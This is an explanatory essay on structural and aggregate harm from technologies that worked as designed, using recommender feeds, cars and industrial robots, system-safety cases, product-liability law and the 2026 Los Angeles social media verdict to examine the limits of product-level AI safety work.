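# Technologies That Worked as Designed and Caused Harm at Scale: Recommender Systems, Cars, Industrial Automation, and the Reach of AI Product Safety

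## The claim and the background it needs

A technology can pass every test that engineers apply to a single unit and still harm a society through its total use. The claim concerns technologies that worked as designed and met the safety rules of their day, but caused great harm once most people had adopted them. This matters for artificial intelligence because much AI safety work examines one model or product at a time. The argument rests mostly on three precedents: recommender systems, cars, and industrial automation.

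Recommender systems are programs that choose what a person sees next on a social network or video site. Platforms tuned them to predict which item would draw a click, a comment or another minute of watching. Critics blame billions of these automated choices for political hostility, the spread of falsehoods and harm to teenagers, though researchers dispute how much of this the recommendations caused.

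The mass-produced car took people where they wanted to go, and over the decades it became safer for its occupants. Meanwhile, cities and suburbs spread out around the car until daily life without one became impractical in many places. Congestion and long commutes came with this sprawl.

Industrial robots weld, paint and lift with great precision, and factories fence them off to protect nearby workers. Some manufacturing towns that adopted them heavily lost jobs that did not come back. Economists disagree about how much of that loss was due to robots rather than trade and other causes.

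An inspector who examined a single feed session, car or robot might have found nothing wrong, although this fits cars imperfectly because early ones also killed people through bad design. Unit-level safety is the safety of one item in normal use, whether a car, a robot, a session with an app or an AI model's answers. Aggregate harm is harm that appears in the total effect of many units and may not be visible in any one of them. In a crash test, for example, engineers run one car into a barrier and measure the forces on the dummies inside. They don't measure a city's traffic, and a car with a perfect score takes up as much road at rush hour as a car of the same size with a poor one.

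A harm that involves large numbers is not necessarily aggregate in this sense. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) contrasts one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all choose unsafe actions because of a problem in their decision-making software. The fleet does far more damage than the driver, but a thorough enough test of one vehicle could find the problem, whereas congestion occurs without any such fault.

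### Accident, misuse and structure

AI policy took its vocabulary for this kind of harm largely from a short essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting AI risks into two categories, misuse and accidents. In misuse, people turn AI to unethical ends, such as faking video or building home-made drone bombs. In accidents, a system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, but the causal chain is often much longer, and its earlier steps include the ways a technology changes the conditions under which everyone makes decisions. Structural risk, the term that grew out of the essay, is risk that arises from how a technology changes people's situation and incentives, without malfunction or misuse.

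They illustrate this with the European railway system before 1914. To mobilise, a state had to call up its reserves and move them by train, on schedules that interlocked so tightly that a government had to decide fast and could hardly mobilise only part of its army. A government that feared attack therefore ran a risk by waiting. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis among states acting mostly in defence into a general war, although the trains worked as intended and nobody had to misuse them. Germany's conduct shows how rigid the plans were. It declared war on Russia on 1 August 1914 and then, following its war plan, sent its main armies west through Belgium against France.

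Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that scholars still debate how much the railways mattered. One rival interpretation, which the German historian Fritz Fischer promoted from 1961, emphasizes Germany's own bid for power. The more a government wanted war, the less the timetables explain. The example shows how such a mechanism could work, but it is weak evidence that the mechanism caused the war in 1914 and no evidence of how often it operates elsewhere.

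The essay also contains a test, which has held up better than the example. Suppose one agent had behaved differently, for example that the malicious user had lost access or the engineer had taken more care. If the risk would have fallen substantially, misuse or accident describes it well enough. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural. The essay compares this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

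Cars easily pass this test for structure, since traffic stays the same when one commuter sells a car. A factory owner who refuses robots may just lose orders to a competitor who buys them. Feeds are harder to classify because a handful of companies run them. A platform with a billion users could change a great deal by rewriting its ranking, unless those users left for a rival that still ranked the old way. Whether feeds pass depends on how large an agent the test allows.

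Dafoe later co-wrote a sharper version of the test in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI that matches or exceeds highly skilled people at most non-physical tasks. The paper defines structural risks as harms from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems, where no change to a single person's conduct, or to a single system's alignment or safety controls, would have been enough to prevent the harm. (Alignment here means, roughly, that a system does not knowingly act against its developer's intent.) The 2019 test was about agents, whereas this one explicitly includes the safety controls of the AI system itself. By this definition, engineering on one product cannot by itself remove a structural risk. People can still disagree about whether a particular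 harm, such as that of an engagement-ranked feed, meets the definition.

Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan's scope because such problems often need new norms or institutions, each may need its own approach, and an AI developer has less power over them.

Official documents use a related term, "systemic risk", but define it in different ways. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It defines systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and its chapter on them covers labour markets and human autonomy. The European Union's AI Act applies the term to models that pose risks of large-scale harm. A single model that helped someone make a weapon could therefore count as a systemic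 risk under the Act, but the report would classify the case as malicious use.

"Widespread deployment" is closer to aggregate harm than to structural risk. Aggregate harm describes where damage shows up, while structural risk describes how it comes about. Traffic congestion fits both descriptions. The railway account of 1914 is structural but not aggregate, because the war's damage can't be calculated by adding up the harm from each train.

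### Why the categories overlap

Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves describe an awkward case, in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed brittle machine vision, which would make the crash an accident in the technical sense. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking system. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash thus involved a car that failed to stop, the engineers' decision to disable its emergency braking, and the career and market pressures behind that decision.

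Whittlestone and a co-author concluded in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk and whether changing them would reduce it more than another measure would. They also distinguish two kinds of case that the word "structural" tends to blur. In the first, existing pressures make an AI system more dangerous, as happened in the Uber case. In the second, AI makes an existing danger worse, for example if better missile tracking tempts states to strike first in a crisis. The three precedents resemble the second kind because the technology changed the setting in which people lived and worked.

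In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) takes a similar view of the overlap and treats accidents and misuse as interdependent with larger social and technical forces, including feedback loops.

A reader of Whittlestone's post thought it still conceded too much to the old categories, since the Uber engineers almost certainly realised they were making the car less safe. One of the post's authors largely agreed, replying that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through "a complicated mixture of all three." One could label each case by the cause that mostly accounts for it, but nobody has defined "mostly".

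Krueger (2023) makes this complaint more forcefully in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. ("X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster.) He argues that "accident" makes an obvious danger sound unpredictable, and that "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the result, when most people involved are only willing to accept some risk to the world for a large personal benefit. He considers the great majority of existential risk from AI structural, and compares it to climate change.

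Several AI safety researchers defended the old words in the comments. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some term for outcomes that the people who turned on an AI never wanted, because newcomers tend to assume that any talk of AI catastrophe is about bad actors. Rohin Shah, later first author on the DeepMind plan, thought that Krueger had the connotations backwards. He argued that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault.

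Shah's worry is fair, since some definitions do include blamelessness. In *What we're missing*, Justin describes structural risks as accumulations of events that can't be blamed on any individual actor or action, and gives crude oil as the classic example because it brought rising seas, microplastics and dirty city air. That goes further than the counterfactual test, since a harm may still happen if one company changes its behavior, even though that company foresaw it. Krueger borrows a finer scale from law, which runs from intent through known side effect, recklessness and negligence to true accident. A platform that knew what its ranking did to some users would fall at a different point on that scale from a carmaker that never imagined the suburbs, even if the structural test treated them alike.

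### Product-level safety engineering and two opposed lessons

Product-level AI safety engineering is work to make an AI model or product safe by training, testing, filtering and monitoring it. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, pay testers to try to break them, put filters around them, watch for suspicious use and restrict who can reach dangerous capabilities. Some of this work is called "system-level", which can mislead. *AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight through which the model acts. The software, permissions and oversight still belong to one product, so they form a much smaller system than the one in system safety, the engineering discipline that counts people, organisations and rules as part of what has to be safe.

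The precedents matter to this work because it examines the same kind of unit as a crash test. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on the study of industrial disasters to argue that good scores for fairness, robustness or alignment are properties of a component. They consider such properties necessary for responsible design but not sufficient for safety, because accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification.

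Evidence from AI itself partly supports the claim. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, finds that checks on a model's outputs miss much of the harm, partly because the children were often the subjects of AI-made material and not its users. But the incidents also involved malicious use and weak governance, so they show that tests of a model can miss harm without showing that well-behaved models together cause it.

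One lesson people draw from the precedents is that safety work on the product cannot address harm of this kind, so the remedy has to come from law, institutions and shared norms. Better bumpers do not reduce traffic if it comes from the number of cars on the road. Similarly, a model trained to refuse every dangerous request could still, through millions of individually helpful answers, weaken its users' judgement or remove the junior jobs in a profession. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. It also reports falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing, but no effect on overall employment. The sources behind the lesson are more moderate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote only that technical investments "are not sufficient by themselves", and Kroll and colleagues want component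 tests to continue.

The opposite lesson is that the makers designed these products for the wrong goal and should have designed them better. A feed that ranks by predicted clicks pursues a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for the goal people care about, and engineers can change that target. A lawyer might look for a design defect, a fault that every correctly made unit shares. AI safety researchers have long treated wrong targets as part of their field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) counted harm from a wrongly specified objective among the accidents the field should prevent. Shah and colleagues likewise regard the specification as a property of the model, so that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment on given inputs.

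Kroll and colleagues retell a medical case that shows how much the choice of target can matter. Developers built a model to identify high-risk patients for extra care and used the cost of patients' past treatment to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs, even though the developers had explicitly worried about bias. Using a better measure of illness would have meant changing the product.

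Cars are the most familiar example of better design reducing harm. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) describes how cars became more powerful and society learned to live with that power through mirrors, crumple zones, seatbelts, airbags and trained drivers. This account is reasonable for crashes but does not apply to sprawl, and one of the measures it lists, driver training, is already outside the product.

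The two lessons differ on whose goal counts as the right one. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as harm against the developer's intent, and a feed that lengthens watching time for a company that sells advertising does what its developer intends. Anyone who calls that target wrong has to say by whose standard and give the company a reason to change it, which may well mean a law. Design would still matter after such a law because, as Shah and colleagues point out, techniques for aligning models to arbitrary targets would let governments regulate models to goals that are hard to specify exactly. A better target is less obvious for cars and robots, since a car that goes where its driver wants, or a robot that welds more cheaply than a person, does what its buyer wanted. An advocate of better design could answer that manufacturers could have made smaller, slower cars, and machines that help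 welders instead of replacing them.

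## What it means for a technology to work as designed

When people say that a technology worked as designed, they may mean any of four things. An engineer may mean that it met its specification, for example that a car's brakes stopped it within the specified distance. A regulator may mean that it met the safety rules in force. A company may mean that it served the company's objective, usually to make money. A user may mean that it served the interests they would still stand by after thinking about how it had affected them. A cigarette can meet the first three standards but not the fourth if the smoker wishes he could stop.

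An American family car of about 1960 did well by most of these standards. It ran as its engineers intended, it sold, and it took its owner where he wanted to go. It also met the safety rules, but this meant little because Congress did not pass a general vehicle safety law until 1966. Whether the car served its owner's considered interests depends on what we compare it with. Once everyone else drove and the shops had moved to the edge of town, he was better off with a car than without one. He might have preferred to live in a town where he needed a car less, but carmakers could not sell him that option.

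A ranked feed meets its specification if it predicts clicks or watch time accurately and sorts posts by the prediction. The United States had no safety standard for feeds when platforms adopted this kind of ranking, so a feed could hardly violate one. The feed serves the platform, which sells ads shown during the time people spend on it. Whether it serves the user is disputed. If someone means to spend five minutes on an app and stays for an hour, the platform counts that as a success whether or not she is glad she stayed.

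A factory robot repeats the same weld to within a fraction of a millimetre, and an interlock stops its arm when somebody opens the gate in the safety fence. The robot's user is the manufacturer that bought it, which usually gets the cheaper and more even welds it paid for.

| | Met its specification | Met the safety rules | Served its maker | Served its users' considered interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
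| Car | Usually | Yes, but early rules were thin | Yes | Mostly, for each buyer taken alone |
| Ranked feed | Yes | Yes, for want of rules | Yes | Disputed |
| Factory robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the user is the factory owner |

The robot does best by the four standards, although critics blame it for lost work in whole towns. The people who lost that work were neither its makers nor its users, so none of the standards covers them. The main complaint about feeds, by contrast, is that they fail their own users. Designers who care only about users therefore still have something to fix, which is one reason feeds are the best of the three cases for people who put their hopes in better design.

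### A malfunction and a decision

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with either an electron beam or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six people in the United States and Canada, and some of them died. In the standard investigation, published in 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found that two of the accidents, both at a hospital in Texas, happened after an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it. One part of the program registered the correction but another did not, so the machine fired the strong beam with no target in the way.

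The manufacturer's earlier models had hardware interlocks that would have blocked such a beam, but the Therac-25 relied on software. Kroll and colleagues use the case to illustrate overconfidence, because operators and regulators kept discounting the incidents. But the Therac-25 did something nobody had specified. After the second Texas accident, the hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced the fault on the machine by practising the correction until they could type it fast enough. A better test of one unit would have found the problem, so the case cannot support a claim about machines that worked as designed.

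The 2018 Uber crash comes closer to a case of technology working as designed, because engineers had deliberately switched off the car's emergency braking. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, as she wheeled a bicycle across a dark road away from any crosswalk. The software labelled her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted her path too late. Uber's engineers had not provided for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

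When the software did predict a collision, it waited one second before responding, a delay that Uber had built in to avoid braking at false alarms. With Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake off, Uber relied on the human operator to step in, but she was looking at her phone. The Board named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

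Much of what the car did in the crash was what its engineers had told it to do. They had specified the wrong behavior, under the commercial pressures that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe. But the crash was not an aggregate harm, because testing one car on a closed track, using a dummy with a bicycle, could have exposed the error.

### Reliability is not safety

System safety is the engineering discipline that deals with accidents like Uber's. Leveson later became its best-known figure, and *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of her lessons to AI. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. It isn't necessary because a car that doesn't start is unreliable but safe, at least while it's in the garage.

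Leveson uses the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, to show why it isn't sufficient. Sensors in the craft's legs were meant to detect touchdown. On the most likely account, the jolt of the legs unfolding, high above the ground, produced brief false signals, as engineers knew it could. The software followed its instructions, treated such a signal as a landing, and shut off the engines about 40 metres up, so the craft fell. The fault was in the software's requirements, which didn't account for these false signals, rather than in a broken leg or a program crash.

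Kroll and colleagues distinguish verification, in which engineers check whether they built the system right, from validation, in which they check whether they built the right system. In practice, they argue, engineers do both by comparing components with a specification under assumed conditions. Validation can therefore miss a bad specification, and neither check generally reveals how a complex system will behave in use. Their example is Boeing, which told regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for putting it into the 737 MAX. The subsystem differed in important ways in the new aircraft, pilots did not learn of the differences, and two airliners crashed. A faulty sensor reading set off the subsystem in both crashes, so they are not pure examples of accidents without a failed part, but the reading should not have been enough to bring down an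 airliner.

Testing a system against its specification can miss dangers that the specification leaves out. In 2016, a Tesla in Florida was on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature, when a truck crossed its path and the car was in a fatal crash. Dobbe reports that the Safety Board found Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck in that position. Checks against the design would therefore have found nothing wrong. The Board also faulted the design for letting the driver stop paying attention for long periods, even though drivers were told to keep their hands on the wheel.

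Dobbe's example of predictive policing is closer to the concerns about feeds and cars. Developers can adjust a crime-forecasting model until its outputs satisfy some measure of fairness. Officers with biased habits may still use its forecasts to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. Those arrests then become data for the next model. Testing only the model would miss this harm because it builds up through use.

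System safety widens the choice of remedies, since one can redesign the car, train the operator, change a manager's bonus or pass a rule. Its limits come from how it defines its subject. Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that, together with particular worst-case environmental conditions, will lead to an accident. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, then work back to the states that lead to them. This gives designers a specific state to rule out, such as a strong beam with no target in place.

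The corresponding state for suburban sprawl is hard to identify. No single moment counts as the accident, and many residents like their suburbs. Leveson's method also draws the system's boundary to include conditions that designers have some control over, and a carmaker has little control over where a county allows houses. Job losses pose a slightly different problem, because a plant closure is a definite event but the plant's owner may regard it as a success.

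The approach can sometimes address slow harm also. Dobbe applies it to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of algorithmic risk scores. Families went into debt and lost homes over a long period, with no single event like a crash. An analyst can still name the loss (a false accusation) and ask which safeguards were missing. According to Dobbe, a controller needs a goal with safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and a model of the process. A platform that records watch time but not what users later think of that time would have a gap in observation. One could define compulsive use by a teenager as a loss and design against it, but "a more hostile politics" would be much harder to define in a way that both the platform and its critics accepted.

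### Design defects and the duty to expect a crash

Lawyers have long had to decide whether a product that worked as designed was badly designed. A car that leaves the factory with a cracked axle has a manufacturing defect, because it does not match the plans. A design defect is a flaw in the plans, and American courts use two main tests to identify one.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. This test works for a chair that tips over, but less well for the way a car's frame bends in a collision at a particular angle, because ordinary consumers have no specific expectations about that. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits. Many states also require the injured person to show a reasonable alternative design, a feasible change that would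 have reduced the harm at acceptable cost and without making the product much less useful. California allows either test. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff there shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer can be required to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

For cars, courts had to decide whether a collision counted as part of the intended use. In 1964 Erling Larsen had a head-on collision in a Chevrolet Corvair, and the steering column was driven back into his head. He claimed that the column's design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the collision. General Motors replied that it had no duty to design for collisions because they were not part of a car's intended purpose. Another federal appeals court had accepted this argument in *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), but the Eighth Circuit rejected it in *Larsen v. General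 Motors* (1968). The court reasoned that collisions are a frequent and inevitable result of normal driving, so a carmaker must take reasonable care to limit the injuries they cause. The carmaker does not have to build a crash-proof car, and it is liable only for the extra injury that its design caused.

*Larsen* made it much harder for a maker to defend a product just by saying that it had worked as designed. The design has to allow for what the maker can foresee happening in ordinary use. This reasoning could be extended to mass adoption more easily than the legal tests could. By the 1950s anyone could foresee a road full of cars, but the tests start from an injured person and a better version of the product that injured him, such as the safer steering column in Larsen's case. No change to one neighbour's car would clear a commuter's traffic jam, and a welder who loses his job to a robot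 has lost wages, for which product liability law generally gives no remedy.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a jury applied related ideas to social media feeds. The plaintiff, Kaley, identified in court papers as K.G.M., said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and that compulsive use contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

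Both companies had tried to end the case before it reached a jury, citing the First Amendment and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) refused to end it. Meta argued that infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so that the page never ends, had merely led K.G.M. to content. Kuhl answered that a feature that drives someone to keep watching harmful content can itself be a cause of harm, and that K.G.M. had testified that the scrolling harmed her. K.G.M. had given similar testimony about YouTube's autoplay, which starts the next video without a click. Kuhl left the jury to decide what had caused K.G.M.'s injuries.

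Two claims remained, negligence and negligent failure to warn. The jury never decided whether either app was a defective product, though some accounts describe the case differently. AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, for example, says the plaintiff's lawyers treated the apps as defectively designed goods. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, jurors found that the company was negligent in the "design or operation" of Instagram and that this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They also found that Meta knew or should have known of the danger to minors in foreseeable use, and that a reasonable company would have warned of it. They made corresponding findings against YouTube. Product liability traditionally covers tangible goods, and SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* treats its extension to platform features as an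 open question and argues for it.

Some simple evidence supported the claim about warnings. Neither K.G.M. nor her mother had ever seen a statement about Instagram's safety. Her mother learned of the dangers from a television programme long after K.G.M. had started using the apps, and testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known about them.

The jurors deliberated for nine days and were not unanimous. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. On 9 June Kuhl denied the companies' motions to throw out the verdict or hold a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Meta's features had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*.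 Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and YouTube followed on 13 July, with detailed arguments to follow in later filings, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). An appeals court that read Section 230 more broadly could overturn the verdict without rejecting any of the jury's findings about K.G.M.

No second Los Angeles jury had decided a case of this kind by early November 2026. A Florida teenager known as R.K.C. settled with TikTok, YouTube and Snap and in July dropped his case against Meta, which said it had paid him nothing, according to TechCrunch's *Social media addiction lawsuit against Meta is dropped* (2026). Two more teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., then settled with all four companies. Snap settled last, two days before opening statements, as The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*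 (2026) reports. These settlements are poor evidence for or against harm, because settling also saves a company legal fees and keeps its executives off the witness stand.

### Can one separate the feed from what is in it?

The best-known objection to the verdict is a thought experiment in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), in which Instagram keeps its infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications but shows only videos of drying paint. The article argues that nobody would become addicted or sue, because the features matter only for the posts they deliver, and that a lawsuit over design is therefore really a lawsuit over content. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, calls the distinction between design and content "illusory" in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social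 media feed*. He expects plaintiffs to sue over design whenever they can, because suing over content would fail. The same article also gives the opposing view that Section 230 exists to spare platforms from policing users' posts, and is much less necessary when the complaint is about a feature the company chose to build.

The paint-drying example shows that content is necessary for the harm, but the features may still add to it. The steering column in Larsen's Corvair would have hurt nobody without a collision, and the court still held that General Motors could be liable for the additional injury. Researchers could test whether autoplay adds to the harm by giving two groups the same library of videos, turning the feature on for only one of them, and comparing how long they watched and how they fared.

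Ranking is much harder to separate from content in this way, because its function is to choose what people see. Changing the ranking changes what they see, so a court that ordered a change would be interfering with something quite like an editor's choice. Kuhl's reasoning is strongest for infinite scroll and autoplay, which work the same way whatever the posts contain. It is less helpful for a complaint that engagement ranking promotes angry politics.

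Negligence law did not require the jury to find that the apps were the only cause, or even the main one. It was enough that they were a substantial factor (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The companies pointed to K.G.M.'s family history, her troubles at home and at school, and her learning disabilities, and the jury could have accepted that all of these mattered and still found for her. Lawyers and judges pick test cases to help resolve thousands of other lawsuits, so the plaintiffs are not a random sample of users, and a verdict for one of them gives no estimate of how many other teenagers the same features harmed. A verdict for Meta would have been equally weak evidence that the features are harmless.

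The trial also did not add up the benefits. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* quotes Goldman's complaint that communities that depend on social media had no voice in the trial, although a redesign could hurt them. A court can consider benefits when it asks what a reasonable company would have done, but it hears mainly from the two parties to the case.

School districts brought the claims that came closest to aggregate harm, saying that addictive platforms had disrupted their schools and forced costs on them. Kuhl rejected four of these claims in June 2024, partly because a district does not itself become addicted and its students' addiction does not physically injure it (Insurance Journal, 2024). *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* (Curley, 2026) reports that a California appeals court agreed in November 2026 that the four districts could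 not sue for negligence or nuisance. Districts have done better elsewhere in the litigation, where the first one chosen for trial obtained settlements from all the companies, as The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* notes. In the California courts, however, the four districts could not recover the costs they attributed to harm across thousands of students, even though K.G.M. could recover for the same kind of harm to herself.

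## How safe units add up to harm: scale and incentives

The California school districts complained about the total cost to their schools of harm to thousands of individual students. Adding up separate harms is the simplest way for damage to grow with the number of users. There are at least three others, and they differ in how much a test of one unit can reveal. In the formulas below, n is the number of users, N is the number of people who could become users, and the other letters are constants.

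Harm is proportional when each unit does a little damage regardless of the others, so n units that each do harm h do a total harm of H = hn. Suppose an app seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year. With 100 million users, it would harm 1,000 people a year. A year's trial with 1,000 users would have a 99% chance of finding no cases, though a large enough trial would find some.

Harm is interactive when each user makes things worse for the others. If each user does an amount of harm c to each of the n − 1 others, the total is H = cn(n − 1), so doubling the number of users roughly quadruples the harm when n is large. With one user the total is zero, so no test of a single unit can detect this harm, however long the test runs.

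Threshold harm H is zero while use n is below a critical level T, and jumps to the full loss L when n reaches T. A bus company might cancel its evening route when so many riders have bought cars that fares no longer cover the driver's wages. The rider whose purchase brings fares below wages did only what earlier buyers had done.

Entrenching harm occurs when adoption makes the alternatives worse. If doing without the technology is worth A to each person when nobody has it, and each adopter lowers that value by e, then it is worth A − en once n of N people have adopted. The remaining N − n people lose en(N − n) in total. This total rises until half the population has adopted, then falls to zero when everyone has. By then the adopters have lost any decent way of going back, but counting only non-users' losses would show no harm where the technology had spread furthest.

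### A commuter town

Cars combine interactive and entrenching harm. In an invented example, 4,000 people travel to work from the same suburb each morning, by car or by bus. If n of them drive, the drive takes 10 + 0.01n minutes, so each extra driver slows every other driver by 0.6 seconds. The bus has its own lane, but the bus company runs fewer buses as it loses riders, so the bus journey, including the wait, takes 40 + 0.0025n minutes.

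Before anyone owns a car, all 4,000 commuters take the bus, and the trip takes 40 minutes. The first person to drive gets to work in about 10. Others follow, because with n drivers the car is 30 − 0.0075n minutes faster than the bus, so driving saves time until n reaches 4,000. At 3,000 drivers the car takes 40 minutes, as long as the bus originally did, but the bus now takes 47.5, so the remaining riders still save time by switching. Eventually all 4,000 drive and the trip takes 50 minutes, ten more than before there were cars, even though each person chose the faster way to work.

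| Drivers | Minutes by car | Minutes by bus | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40 | 40 |
| 1,333 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.7 |
| 3,000 | 40 | 47.5 | 41.9 |
| 4,000 | 50 | – | 50 |

Banning cars would save everyone ten minutes, but limiting the number of drivers would reduce the average journey further. With n drivers, total travel time is n(10 + 0.01n) + (4,000 − n)(40 + 0.0025n), which simplifies to 160,000 − 20n + 0.0075n². This is smallest when n = 20/0.015, or about 1,333 drivers, and the average journey is then about 36.7 minutes. The limit would be hard to maintain because any bus rider could save 20 minutes by getting a car. Bus riders would also be slightly worse off than they were before cars.

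Suppose engineers make every car much safer in a crash. Crash risk appears in neither formula, so driving is still quicker whenever fewer than 4,000 people drive, everyone still ends up travelling for 50 minutes, and the average journey is still shortest with 1,333 drivers. The safer cars save lives, which may well matter more than ten minutes a day, but they don't shorten anybody's journey.

Safer cars could even lengthen journeys if fear of crashes had kept some people on the bus. Suppose 4,000 commuters treat the danger of driving as equivalent to 3 extra minutes of travel. The bus takes 49 minutes, and 3,600 of them drive, which takes 46 minutes plus the 3 minutes' worth of danger. When carmakers remove the danger, the other 400 switch to driving and everyone's journey takes 50 minutes. All 4,000 are slightly worse off than before, even counting the gain in safety.

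That odd result depends on the decline of the bus service. If the town paid to keep the bus journey at 40 minutes however few people took it, commuters would switch to driving only until the drive also took 40 minutes, which happens at 3,000 drivers. Everyone's commute would then take as long as it did before cars, so the whole ten-minute loss comes from the entrenching part of the harm.

Real towns are more complicated, because cars take people to places no bus serves and new road space attracts extra trips. Researchers have measured these extra trips and call the effect induced demand.

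### Why makers leave these costs alone

The delay each driver causes for others is an externality, a good or bad effect on people other than the one who decides. *Networks* (2016) gives an example of a beneficial externality, in which a worker who masters a piece of software makes it easier for her colleagues to learn. In 1920 the English economist Arthur Pigou proposed a remedy for harmful externalities, which *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes* (2021) describes as charging each user of a shared good for the cost she adds for everyone else.

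In the commuter town with 1,333 drivers, one more driver adds 0.01 minutes to each of 1,333 car journeys and 0.0025 minutes to each of 2,667 bus journeys, about 20 minutes in all. A toll worth 20 minutes of a commuter's time would make the car and the bus equally attractive at that number of drivers. Travel time plus any toll would then be equivalent to 43.3 minutes for every commuter. If the town shared out the toll money equally, each would get back the equivalent of 6.7 minutes.

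Without a toll, a carmaker has little reason to reduce the delay its cars cause other drivers. Suppose one maker offers a small car that takes up half as much road, adding 0.005 minutes to every other journey instead of 0.01. If everybody drives, a commuter who buys it saves the others a total of about 20 minutes and herself about 0.3 seconds. She might pay extra for a stronger door frame, which protects her, but hardly anything for the smaller footprint. A maker that spent its money on reducing the footprint would lose customers to one that spent it on comfort. Competition can also make an externality worse, as when buyers choose heavier cars that protect them but put people in lighter ones at greater risk.

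Robots fit this analysis less well. A manufacturer that replaces a welder with a robot imposes a cost on him through the market, by reducing demand for his work. Economists call this a pecuniary externality. In a simple model of a competitive market, it is no reason to tax the robot, because customers and owners together gain at least as much as the welder loses. This holds even if they share none of the gain with him.

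### Do users ever lose?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, uses the idea of externalities to argue that an unsafe technology will rarely make the world much worse if its failures mainly hurt its users. People would not fly if the risk outweighed the value of the trip, so those who do fly are better off on average, despite the occasional crash. The unsafe technologies to worry about are therefore ones that hurt non-users, such as a virus that can escape from a laboratory.

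Garfinkel worries more about externalities from technologies that work properly than about those from safety failures. He doesn't expect the harm that safety failures do to outsiders to last forever, because danger discourages people from using a technology and gives engineers a reason to fix it. These pressures don't apply to a technology that works perfectly while doing great harm to outsiders.

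One reply to Garfinkel is that rivalry can make people accept great danger. During the Cold War, American policymakers weighed the risk of accidents against military advantage when deciding how many nuclear-armed bombers to keep in the air, and one of the bombers crashed in Greenland in 1968. Garfinkel accepts that such cases exist but thinks weapons of mass destruction offer their owners unusually large benefits. Competition between AI developers raises the question of whether they would also accept great danger. His argument also holds only if users know the risks and act on them, which many smokers long did not.

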